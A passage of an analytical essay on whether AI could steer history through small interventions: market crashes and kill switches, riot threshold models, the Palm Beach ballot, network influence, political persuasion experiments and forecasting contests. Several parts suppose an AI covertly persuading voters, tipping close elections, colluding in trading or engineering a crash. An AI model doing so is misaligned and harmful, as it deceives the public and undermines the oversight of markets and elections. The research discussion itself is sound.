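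The search would be easier than Friedman's in one respect. A trader who profits from turmoil doesn't need to choose who governs Russia afterwards or how far prices fall, and may need only a rough forecast of their direction. But crashes are rare, so a model that learned only from its own trades would have few examples. It could practise in a simulated market, but it would probably find tricks that work only in the simulation, as happened with Greer's trebuchet designs. To profit from a crash, it would also have to place its bets beforehand, and surveillance staff could look for those bets.

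Accidental and deliberate crashes call for different safeguards. Firms can reduce herding by using a wider variety of models and borrowing less. Pausing trading gives people time to step in when programs are reacting to one another by accident. A model deliberately causing a crash could anticipate the pause and plan for it, and Chinese investors did anticipate one in 2016.

The Bank has concentrated on herding. Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026 and said that the Bank would test whether AI agents herd in ways that deepen a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI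 risks to financial system*, 2026).

Much of that testing takes place in Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that language models will manage investments in a simulated market alongside programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

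Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of investors using language models in place of people, and found that the models were less inclined to follow the crowd. This early result is reassuring about herding in which investors copy others and ignore what they know themselves. It is weaker evidence about the kind that worries the Bank most, in which a thousand copies of one model may all sell at the same moment because they process the same news in the same way, without responding to one another.

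Breeden raised this problem at a conference in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her warning that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She said the Bank and its partners were considering whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse. In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

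Few firms seem to have given AI the freedom that these warnings assume. In July 2026 the Bank of England said that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. It expected this to change if AI began to outperform older models in tests. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

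The committee still thought the use of such agents in the most important financial functions was limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey published that October, 80% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Those figures cover every kind of financial business, from payments to customer service, so the share of firms that let an AI trade freely could be higher or lower.

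## Riots, elections and the spread of opinions

Friedman's caller wants to bring down a government, and whether a government falls can depend on how many neighbours each person would need to see in the street before joining a protest. Nobody records those numbers, whereas stock exchanges record every order.

### One person in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

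If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because nobody else will join a single rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The same reasoning works for any crowd. If F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r is the share already rioting, then the share rioting a moment later is

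next r = F(r),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this on crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When most thresholds are close to the average, hardly anyone is ready to start, and the riot stops at about six people or fewer. When their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, passes about 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100.

A poll that measured only the average threshold would miss this jump. Near the jump, even perfect statistics for a whole city would not be enough to predict what a particular crowd will do, because the standard deviation of thresholds in a random crowd of 100 typically differs from the city's by about 0.9. Granovetter calculated that if all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city, 37% of random crowds of 100 contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain one such person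 but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

Real crowds may be less easily tipped by small changes than the crowds in the example. Granovetter also ran simulations in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers. The riot of 100 then usually shrank to a single rioter, but the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds, and so more predictable. If each of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd has a 1% chance of joining in on impulse, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, which is enough to set off everyone else.

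An agitator could exploit this without knowing any thresholds. In the second crowd, an outsider who breaks another window brings the number of rioters to two, and the rest follow. If nothing happens, the agitator can try again with another crowd. This trial and error requires little foresight, but the agitator must be on the spot and risks arrest at each attempt.

Thresholds are especially hard to learn before a revolution because people hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to conceal it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can then seem unshakeable even when many of its supporters are pretending. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few people stop pretending, which makes the opposition look larger still, and support for the government may collapse. The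 revolutions in Eastern Europe later that year surprised the protesters as well as the leaders.

Kuran's theory makes it more plausible that a trivial event could bring down a government, but it also explains why a planner would have trouble choosing the event. An AI that could read private messages would know more than a pollster. But secret police have long tried to learn the same things, and people who suspect that someone is reading their messages write less of what they think. Some people may not know what they would do until they see their neighbours in the street.

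### The butterfly ballot

In 2000 Theresa LePore, who ran elections in Palm Beach County, Florida, spread the presidential candidates over two facing pages, reportedly to make the type larger. Voters chose a candidate by punching a hole in a column between the pages. George W. Bush, listed first on the left, had the first hole. Al Gore was listed second on the left but had the third hole, because the second belonged to Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate at the top of the right-hand page. Some people who wanted to vote for Gore punched the second hole by mistake.

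In *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), Wand, Shotts and colleagues estimated how many voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, chose Pat Buchanan by mistake in the 2000 presidential election because of the county's "butterfly" ballot. They compared election-day voters with the county's absentee voters, whose ballot had an ordinary layout. The table gives Buchanan's share of the vote on each kind of ballot.

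| Voters in Palm Beach County | Ordinary ballot | Butterfly ballot |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 0.22% | 0.85% |
| Those who chose the Democrat for the Senate | 0.17% | 1.02% |
| Those who chose Buchanan's party for the Senate | 8.08% | 5.90% |

At the absentee rate, Buchanan would have won 854 votes on election day. He won 3,310, so about 2,456 of them look like mistakes. A second estimate applies the difference of 0.85 percentage points in the Democratic row to the 269,835 people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate on election day, which gives about 2,300 mistaken votes. Nine in ten absentee voters who chose that candidate had also chosen Gore, so Wand and colleagues conclude that Gore lost at least 2,000 votes because of the ballot. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

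Buchanan's share did not differ significantly between absentee and other voters in any other Florida county, which is evidence against the possibility that the gap in Palm Beach came from differences between the voters unrelated to the ballot. Wand and colleagues also compared 3,053 counties nationwide and found that Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of votes for Buchanan. The evidence that the layout changed the result is about as good as evidence for a small cause of a historical event can be.

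The layout mattered only because the election was nearly tied, and nobody knew it would be when LePore designed the ballot. The 2,000 votes were 0.03% of the 5.8 million that Bush and Gore together received in Florida. Suppose a forecaster that summer could say only that the margin would be within five percentage points of a tie, with every value equally likely. The chance that losing 2,000 votes would make Gore lose the state was then about 1 in 300. For that to change who became president, Florida also had to be the state that decided the election.

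Someone who wanted Gore to lose could have foreseen which way the errors would go, because Bush's hole was where voters expected it and Gore's was not. They could also have estimated the number of errors by testing the ballot on a few thousand people. But to use that knowledge, they would have had to put bad ballots in many counties and hope that one of the states would be close.

A near-tie makes many other small causes decisive. Wand and colleagues cite the *Miami Herald*'s inspection of Florida ballots on which the machines had found no vote for president. Gore would have won by 332 or 242 votes under two standards for judging these ballots, and Bush by 407 or 152 under two others. Anything else that shifted a few hundred votes, such as a badly placed polling station, could have changed the result.

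LePore told a reporter two days after the election that she would never use the design again.

### The same songs in eight groups

Nobody can rerun the 2000 election to see how often Bush would win, but researchers can do something similar with music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes one such experiment, also known as Music Lab. The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others, randomly assigned to one of eight groups called worlds, also saw how many earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

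Every group had the same songs, all starting with no downloads, but a song's final popularity varied between groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. The gap between hits and failures widened, and hits became harder to predict.

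Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. This is right about knowledge of tastes in general, because the eight groups were random samples of the same visitors, and even perfect market research would have predicted the same chart for all of them. But each group contained different people, who arrived in a different order. Someone could in principle have calculated all eight charts, but they would have needed to know the tastes of thousands of teenagers, how each would respond to the counts, and when each would visit the site.

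Forecasting a hit is much easier after watching the first downloads. If two equally good songs start with one download each, and each listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far, then at the start either song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the songs reach 50 downloads each, their final shares will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%.

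The effect of a push shrinks at the same time. When two songs have one download each, adding one fake download to a song raises its expected final share from 50% to 67%. When they have 50 each, it raises that share by half a percentage point. An early push therefore takes few fake downloads but is unreliable. One extra download at the start raises the song's chance of finishing ahead from 50% to 75%.

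In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts deliberately reversed the popularity ranking, so that 12,207 participants saw false information about which songs others liked. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. The experimenters controlled the website and could change every song's count at once, which an outsider could not easily do.

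### Choosing whom to reach

A planner can look for a good group of people to persuade first, rather than for one decisive person. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) asked how to choose k people so that an idea or product spreads as far as possible. They assumed that the planner knows who influences whom and how influence spreads. In one of their models, each person who adopts the idea gets one chance to persuade each acquaintance, with a known probability of success.

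Finding the best k people is NP-hard. To see why, suppose each candidate is certain to persuade everyone on a fixed list, and those people persuade nobody else. The planner then has to choose k lists that together contain as many people as possible. Deciding whether k lists can cover everybody is the NP-complete problem Set Cover, so a fast method for choosing the best k people would also solve Set Cover quickly.

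A simple method still gets fairly close. It first picks the person who would reach the most people on average, then whoever would add the most to that, and so on until it has k people. Suppose Ann and Bob can each reach five people, with no overlap, and Carol can reach six, three of Ann's and three of Bob's. The method picks Carol first. Adding Ann or Bob then brings the total to eight, whereas Ann and Bob together would have reached ten.

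Kempe and colleagues proved that this method always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a person adds no more to a large group than to a smaller part of it. At any step, adding all k members of the best group would close the gap between the current reach and the best possible. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap or more. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most

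(1 − 1/k)^k < 1/e ≈ 37%

of the best result. The program has to estimate each person's reach by simulation, which lowers the guarantee very slightly.

The guarantee covers a version of Granovetter's model in which the planner does not know anyone's threshold and treats every value as equally likely. It fails if, for instance, everybody adopts the idea once half of their acquaintances have. Two people may then achieve together what neither could alone, so returns no longer diminish. Kempe and colleagues show that for models with fixed thresholds like this, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P = NP. Because this is a worst-case result, a planner might still find a good group in a particular town. Sharp tipping points can give one extra person a very large effect, but they also make a good group harder to find.

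Kempe and colleagues tested their method in simulations on a network of 10,748 physicists who had written papers together. In the version with unknown thresholds, their method reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most connections. In another version, each joint paper gave a physicist a 10% chance of persuading a co-author, and an idea could spread from one well-chosen physicist to almost a quarter of the network. But the idea spread so easily that other well-connected physicists would probably have done about as well. With more than 12 starting people, choosing at random worked better than choosing the best connected. When the chance was only 1%, each starting person won over about three others.

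Real planners seldom have a map of who influences whom. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested a method that does not need one. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people are counted as friends by many others. The planner therefore picks households at random and approaches one friend of each household rather than the household itself.

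The trial covered 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. For 22 months, health workers visited some households every month to give advice about pregnancy and infant care. Airoldi and Christakis varied the share of households visited in each village from none to all, and chose the households by the friendship method in some villages and purely at random in others. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all the villagers, including those who had received no visits.

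For 34 of the 117 outcomes, the friendship method achieved the same result with an average of 7.4% fewer households. For example, visiting 32% of households spread the belief that fathers should attend prenatal appointments about as well as visiting 39% chosen at random. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, the method helped with 93 outcomes but needed only 2.9% fewer households on average. The method helped more in villages where the workers visited few households.

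Kim and colleagues had more mixed results in an earlier trial in 32 Honduran villages, described in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (2015). In villages where they started with people's friends, villagers redeemed 74.3% of the available tickets for multivitamins, compared with about 61% under the least successful method. For chlorine to purify water, the figure was around 55% whichever method they used.

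Starting with the best-connected people can even be a mistake. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, simulated networks of 100 people who adopt a new behaviour once 15% of their contacts have. Starting with the ten best-connected people spread the behaviour to everyone in a randomly linked network, but to only a little over half of the people when most links led to a few very popular people. The followers of a popular person may have few links to one another, so they don't reinforce the behaviour in each other. Data from 18 of the Honduran villages showed a similar pattern for chlorine but not for multivitamins, though 18 villages are too few to settle the matter.

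Savings of a few percent are useful to a health service on a fixed budget, but they are a far smaller effect than one well-chosen person changing a country. An AI with a detailed map of a country's friendships could probably choose people better than the friendship method does. It would still have to learn how readily each idea spreads, and people have more reason to resist a political campaign than advice about infant care.

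### Political persuasion by AI

A planner who has chosen the right people must still be able to change their minds. Several large experiments have measured how well AI does this in conversation. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes one published in *Nature*. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

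Conversation with an AI model persuades people more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written, and those with the later GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. These figures imply that conversation shifted agreement by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about four points.

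The version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* published in Science reports that the most persuasive arrangement the researchers tried shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points. About 30% of the AI's claims in that arrangement were inaccurate. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Persuasion was much more closely linked to packing the conversation with information. Much the same approach worked on many people. If the AI had succeeded by finding each person's weak spot, tailoring should have helped far more. An AI that had read years of somebody's messages might gain more from tailoring.

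People who change their opinion in a survey may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this on a range of political topics and found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions. This removes one reason to dismiss the earlier results, but the participants had agreed to join a study and talk to an AI about politics.

The phone call to Tbilisi depends on nobody noticing anything unusual. The closest test of unnoticed persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment from November. For eight weeks, a chatbot tried to change its users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) without telling them. The researchers chose this subject partly because it would come up naturally in many conversations. In a separate survey experiment,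 an AI openly argued against the views of 1,406 people in a single conversation with each. This moved their views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times the effect of the eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

The comparison probably overstates how persuasive the open conversation would be in ordinary use, because people in survey experiments give the subject their full attention, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot have come for something else. But a hidden persuader would face the same inattention outside an experiment.

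These experiments are better evidence for broad, modest influence than for small, aimed interventions. Suppose that a conversation with an AI leads one voter in 50 to switch sides by election day. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so overturning Bush's 537-vote lead would have taken 269 switches, or about 13,500 conversations. Overturning a lead of one percentage point in Florida would have taken about 1.5 million. An AI could hold that many conversations cheaply, so the campaign might still be small in money terms. But it would involve 1.5 million people, and the other side could run its own. The AI could rely on the smaller number only if it knew where a near-tie was coming, which depends on how accurate political forecasts are.

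Averages over thousands of people cannot show whether an AI could talk a particular minister into a decision. Even if chaos in the brain rules out simulating the minister in detail, an AI that the minister consulted every day could adjust its approach after each reply. The eight-week experiment came closest to testing this kind of long-term access and found little effect, but it involved ordinary users and a single policy. Nobody has published a comparable test on people in power.

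## Forecasting contests and what people and AI can foresee

An AI that wanted to tip a close election would first have to predict which elections would be close. Forecasting contests measure how well people and AI systems can make such predictions. The organisers ask for the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, then score the answers once the outcome is known.

### What a score measures

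The most common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

Now suppose that the best estimate anyone could make from a given set of information is q. A forecaster with that information who answers p will score, on average,

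(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. The second part remains however well the forecaster reasons. If q is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and an overconfident forecast of 90% scores 0.25. A superintelligence with the same information would also average 0.21.

Better information can lower the second part. Suppose public polls imply a 50% chance of winning for a candidate in each of a hundred races, and private polls show that the chance is 80% in half of the races and 20% in the rest. The best possible average score then falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A forecaster can improve by reasoning better until p reaches q, and after that only by learning something new.

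A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The crowd's probabilities were generally well calibrated, though biased in some high-stakes areas. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since anyone can achieve it in two-candidate races by giving every candidate 50%.

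### Experts, superforecasters and distance in time

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s. He had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" meant if they could differ so much (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Flahavan summarises the book in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, writing that the experts were not very good at prediction and that confident pundits were the worst. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. The experts' accuracy fell close to chance for events about five years away.

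In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, began a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team found that a small group of volunteers did consistently well, and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters looked up how often similar events had happened, broke large questions into smaller ones and revised their answers often. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants' forecasts 100 days ahead, which is a large gain, though still over a horizon of less than a year.

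Forecast accuracy falls faster on some subjects than on others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. A weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence, while a border can move after a sudden political collapse. Such a collapse can surprise most people, partly because citizens hide what they think of their rulers.

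### Keeping the answers out of the test

Testing AI on past events can easily give inflated results, because a language model may have read about the outcome during training, or a web search may return a page edited after the event. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, describes a system tested on two sets of questions whose answers were already known. It achieved a Brier score of 0.108, where lower is better, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers had found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results, and the lead was so small that even this leak might explain it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* concludes that no claim of parity with superforecasters had yet ruled out both leakage and luck.

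The safest remedy is to ask only about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, does this with two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from published figures, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and are more often about one-off events.

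Waiting for answers prevents leakage, but it favours questions that resolve soon. An entry can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days. A forecast that an AI makes today about 2031 can't be scored until 2031, and by then its developers will have replaced the AI several times.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By the following April the gap was 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. If the superforecasters' forecasts were the best possible, a gap of 0.017 would mean that the AI's forecasts typically differed from theirs by about 13 percentage points.

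In July 2026 several systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI. The Cassi system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, has another model review their reasoning, and then produces a final probability. It was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

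The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are still being measured against them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. As of April, the newest models had answered none of the questions in the original human sample. The institute therefore has to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores, and it concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

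Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. A program that copied the price would score as well as the market without any skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants with the price they were given. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough answered questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would by luck pass an ordinary test for beating it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

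Metaculus avoids both problems by testing bots and people at the same time and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten bots with the best results on the other questions.

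Each team's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A bot score of zero means the bots and the professionals performed equally well, and a score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. The table combines results from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

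| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still have a slight edge, since nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring and four did in the summer. Only the best bots are this good. The combined forecast of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

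Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest also open to people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that an AI had won it for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reported that bots held five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. One win in a contest with many entrants is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because the winner has usually had some luck.

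Prediction markets are not an upper limit on accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made for 16 races the day before November's US elections. Superforecasters averaged 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won a race in Alaska that was still undecided. Nearly two fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market 43%. If the Democrat lost in Alaska, the superforecasters' lead would grow, but their average would rise by 0.022, more than the original gap. Sixteen races are too few to show who forecasts better in general.

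Some developers report large profits from AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes this and similar accounts. But people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences, so even accurate accounts are weak evidence of how AI traders do on average.

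### Questions years ahead

Nearly all of these results concern the next few weeks or months. The evidence about how well AI can forecast further ahead is indirect and comes mostly from human forecasts. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of AI's development that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo could extend steady trends in computing, but few political trends are as steady.

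Even the best forecasters can misjudge steady trends. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

### The prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. These contests can test that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that much of the error is unavoidable because the events are partly random, and that people are already near the limit of accuracy. In terms of the formula above, they thought that p is already close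 to q and that nobody can reduce q(1 − q) much.

By December 2026 no contest had shown an AI clearly beating a team of the best people, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not been disproved, if "trained humans" means professionals and superforecasters. If it means people with ordinary training, the prediction is more doubtful, because the best bots beat six of Metaculus's ten professionals in the summer. The contests also mix geopolitics with business, sport and science. Narayanan and Kapoor said the prediction needed care, because it is unclear how much to allow for well-known human faults such as poor calibration.

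Their reason is harder to test than the prediction. If people are near the limit of what can be foreseen, AI should stop improving soon after it catches up with them. The bots almost matched people in both the spring and the summer, but two seasons are too few to show whether the bots have reached a limit or will improve further.

*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post from July 2026, agrees with them about the limit. It compares most forecasting to predicting a match between two top teams, where even a superintelligence could do little better than give the favourite a 60% chance. The post therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than people. It treats such systems as chaotic, although a match can be hard to predict just because the teams are equally good.

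Sport may be a poor guide to how predictable politics is. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* calculates that betting markets on sport score only 0.04 better than someone who answers 50% every time, while Metaculus's professionals score 0.13 better than a similar baseline on mostly geopolitical questions. People have removed about three times as much uncertainty from those questions, so they must be more predictable than sport, but the scores don't measure how much further an AI could improve the forecasts.

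In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor later agreed with co-authors who expect much faster progress that AI will probably reach top marks on existing benchmarks by 2028, but that it will still fail at some routine real-world tasks because rare errors are hard to eliminate. If so, an AI could match the best forecasters and still be unable to act reliably on its forecasts.

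An AI that forecast only as well as people would still change what a planner can do. Alexander estimates that putting a question to a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI can answer thousands of questions in that time. Someone searching for a small intervention needs a forecast for every act they consider, so many cheap forecasts of ordinary quality could be more useful than a few excellent ones.

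### Predicting what an act will cause

Forecasters in the contests mostly predict what will happen, but a planner needs to know how an act would change what happens. A conditional forecast, which estimates the chance of one event if another occurs, often doesn't provide this, although it seems to.

Alexander uses the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election, and stays the same whoever wins. Democrats win 80% of the time when it is bad and 40% when it is good. After a Democratic victory, the chance of a bad economy is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. After a Republican victory, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Both forecasts are correct even though the election has no effect on the economy.

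To find how an election result affects the economy, a forecaster has to compare victories and defeats that happened in the same economic conditions and match them on anything else that influences both the vote and the economy. Ten yes-or-no influences produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than a person could work through, though an AI could. One company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if an important influence is missing from the list.

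About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The experts are also testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect, which they can't do with real history.

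The effects in Friedman's story would be very hard to check outside a game. If a phone call raised the chance of a government's collapse from 10% to 11%, researchers would need to observe about 15,000 cases with the call and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. An AI could still be right about the call, but no one, including the AI, could learn from experience whether its forecasts of such small effects were accurate.

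Researchers can test more ordinary acts in large experiments. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Teams of scientists designed them, combining reminders, small payments and other incentives. About 45% of the programmes clearly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful offered a bonus worth a few cents to people who came back after missing a planned workout.

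Milkman and colleagues had asked other people, including behavioural scientists, to predict the results. The forecasters greatly overestimated the benefits and could not tell which programmes would work best. The winning bonus was cheap and had a measurable effect, but Milkman's team found it by testing 54 ideas at once. Its effect was modest compared with anything in Friedman's story, and only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

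A language model did much better with surveys. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message before answering a question and others don't. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 how people with various backgrounds would respond, and averaged its answers. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, which was at least as good as predictions from people. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

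GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at judging their size, which it tended to exaggerate. It also did considerably worse on large studies that compared many similar treatments, especially when they measured behaviour outside a survey. Survey responses are easier to predict because they record what people say moments after reading a text, and a language model has learned from a great deal of such text. Whether someone goes to the gym in three weeks also depends on the weather, their job and their health. In a study like Milkman's, experts have already discarded the obviously bad ideas, so the remaining differences are small.

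A 2025 paper by Chen, Hu and Lu, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reports more success outside surveys. Their system predicted the findings of 319 field experiments from economics journals with 78% accuracy, though its accuracy varied greatly with the kind of experiment. The experiments were already published, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data. A fair test would be to have a current model rank treatments before a new field experiment begins.

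### Rich data and individual lives

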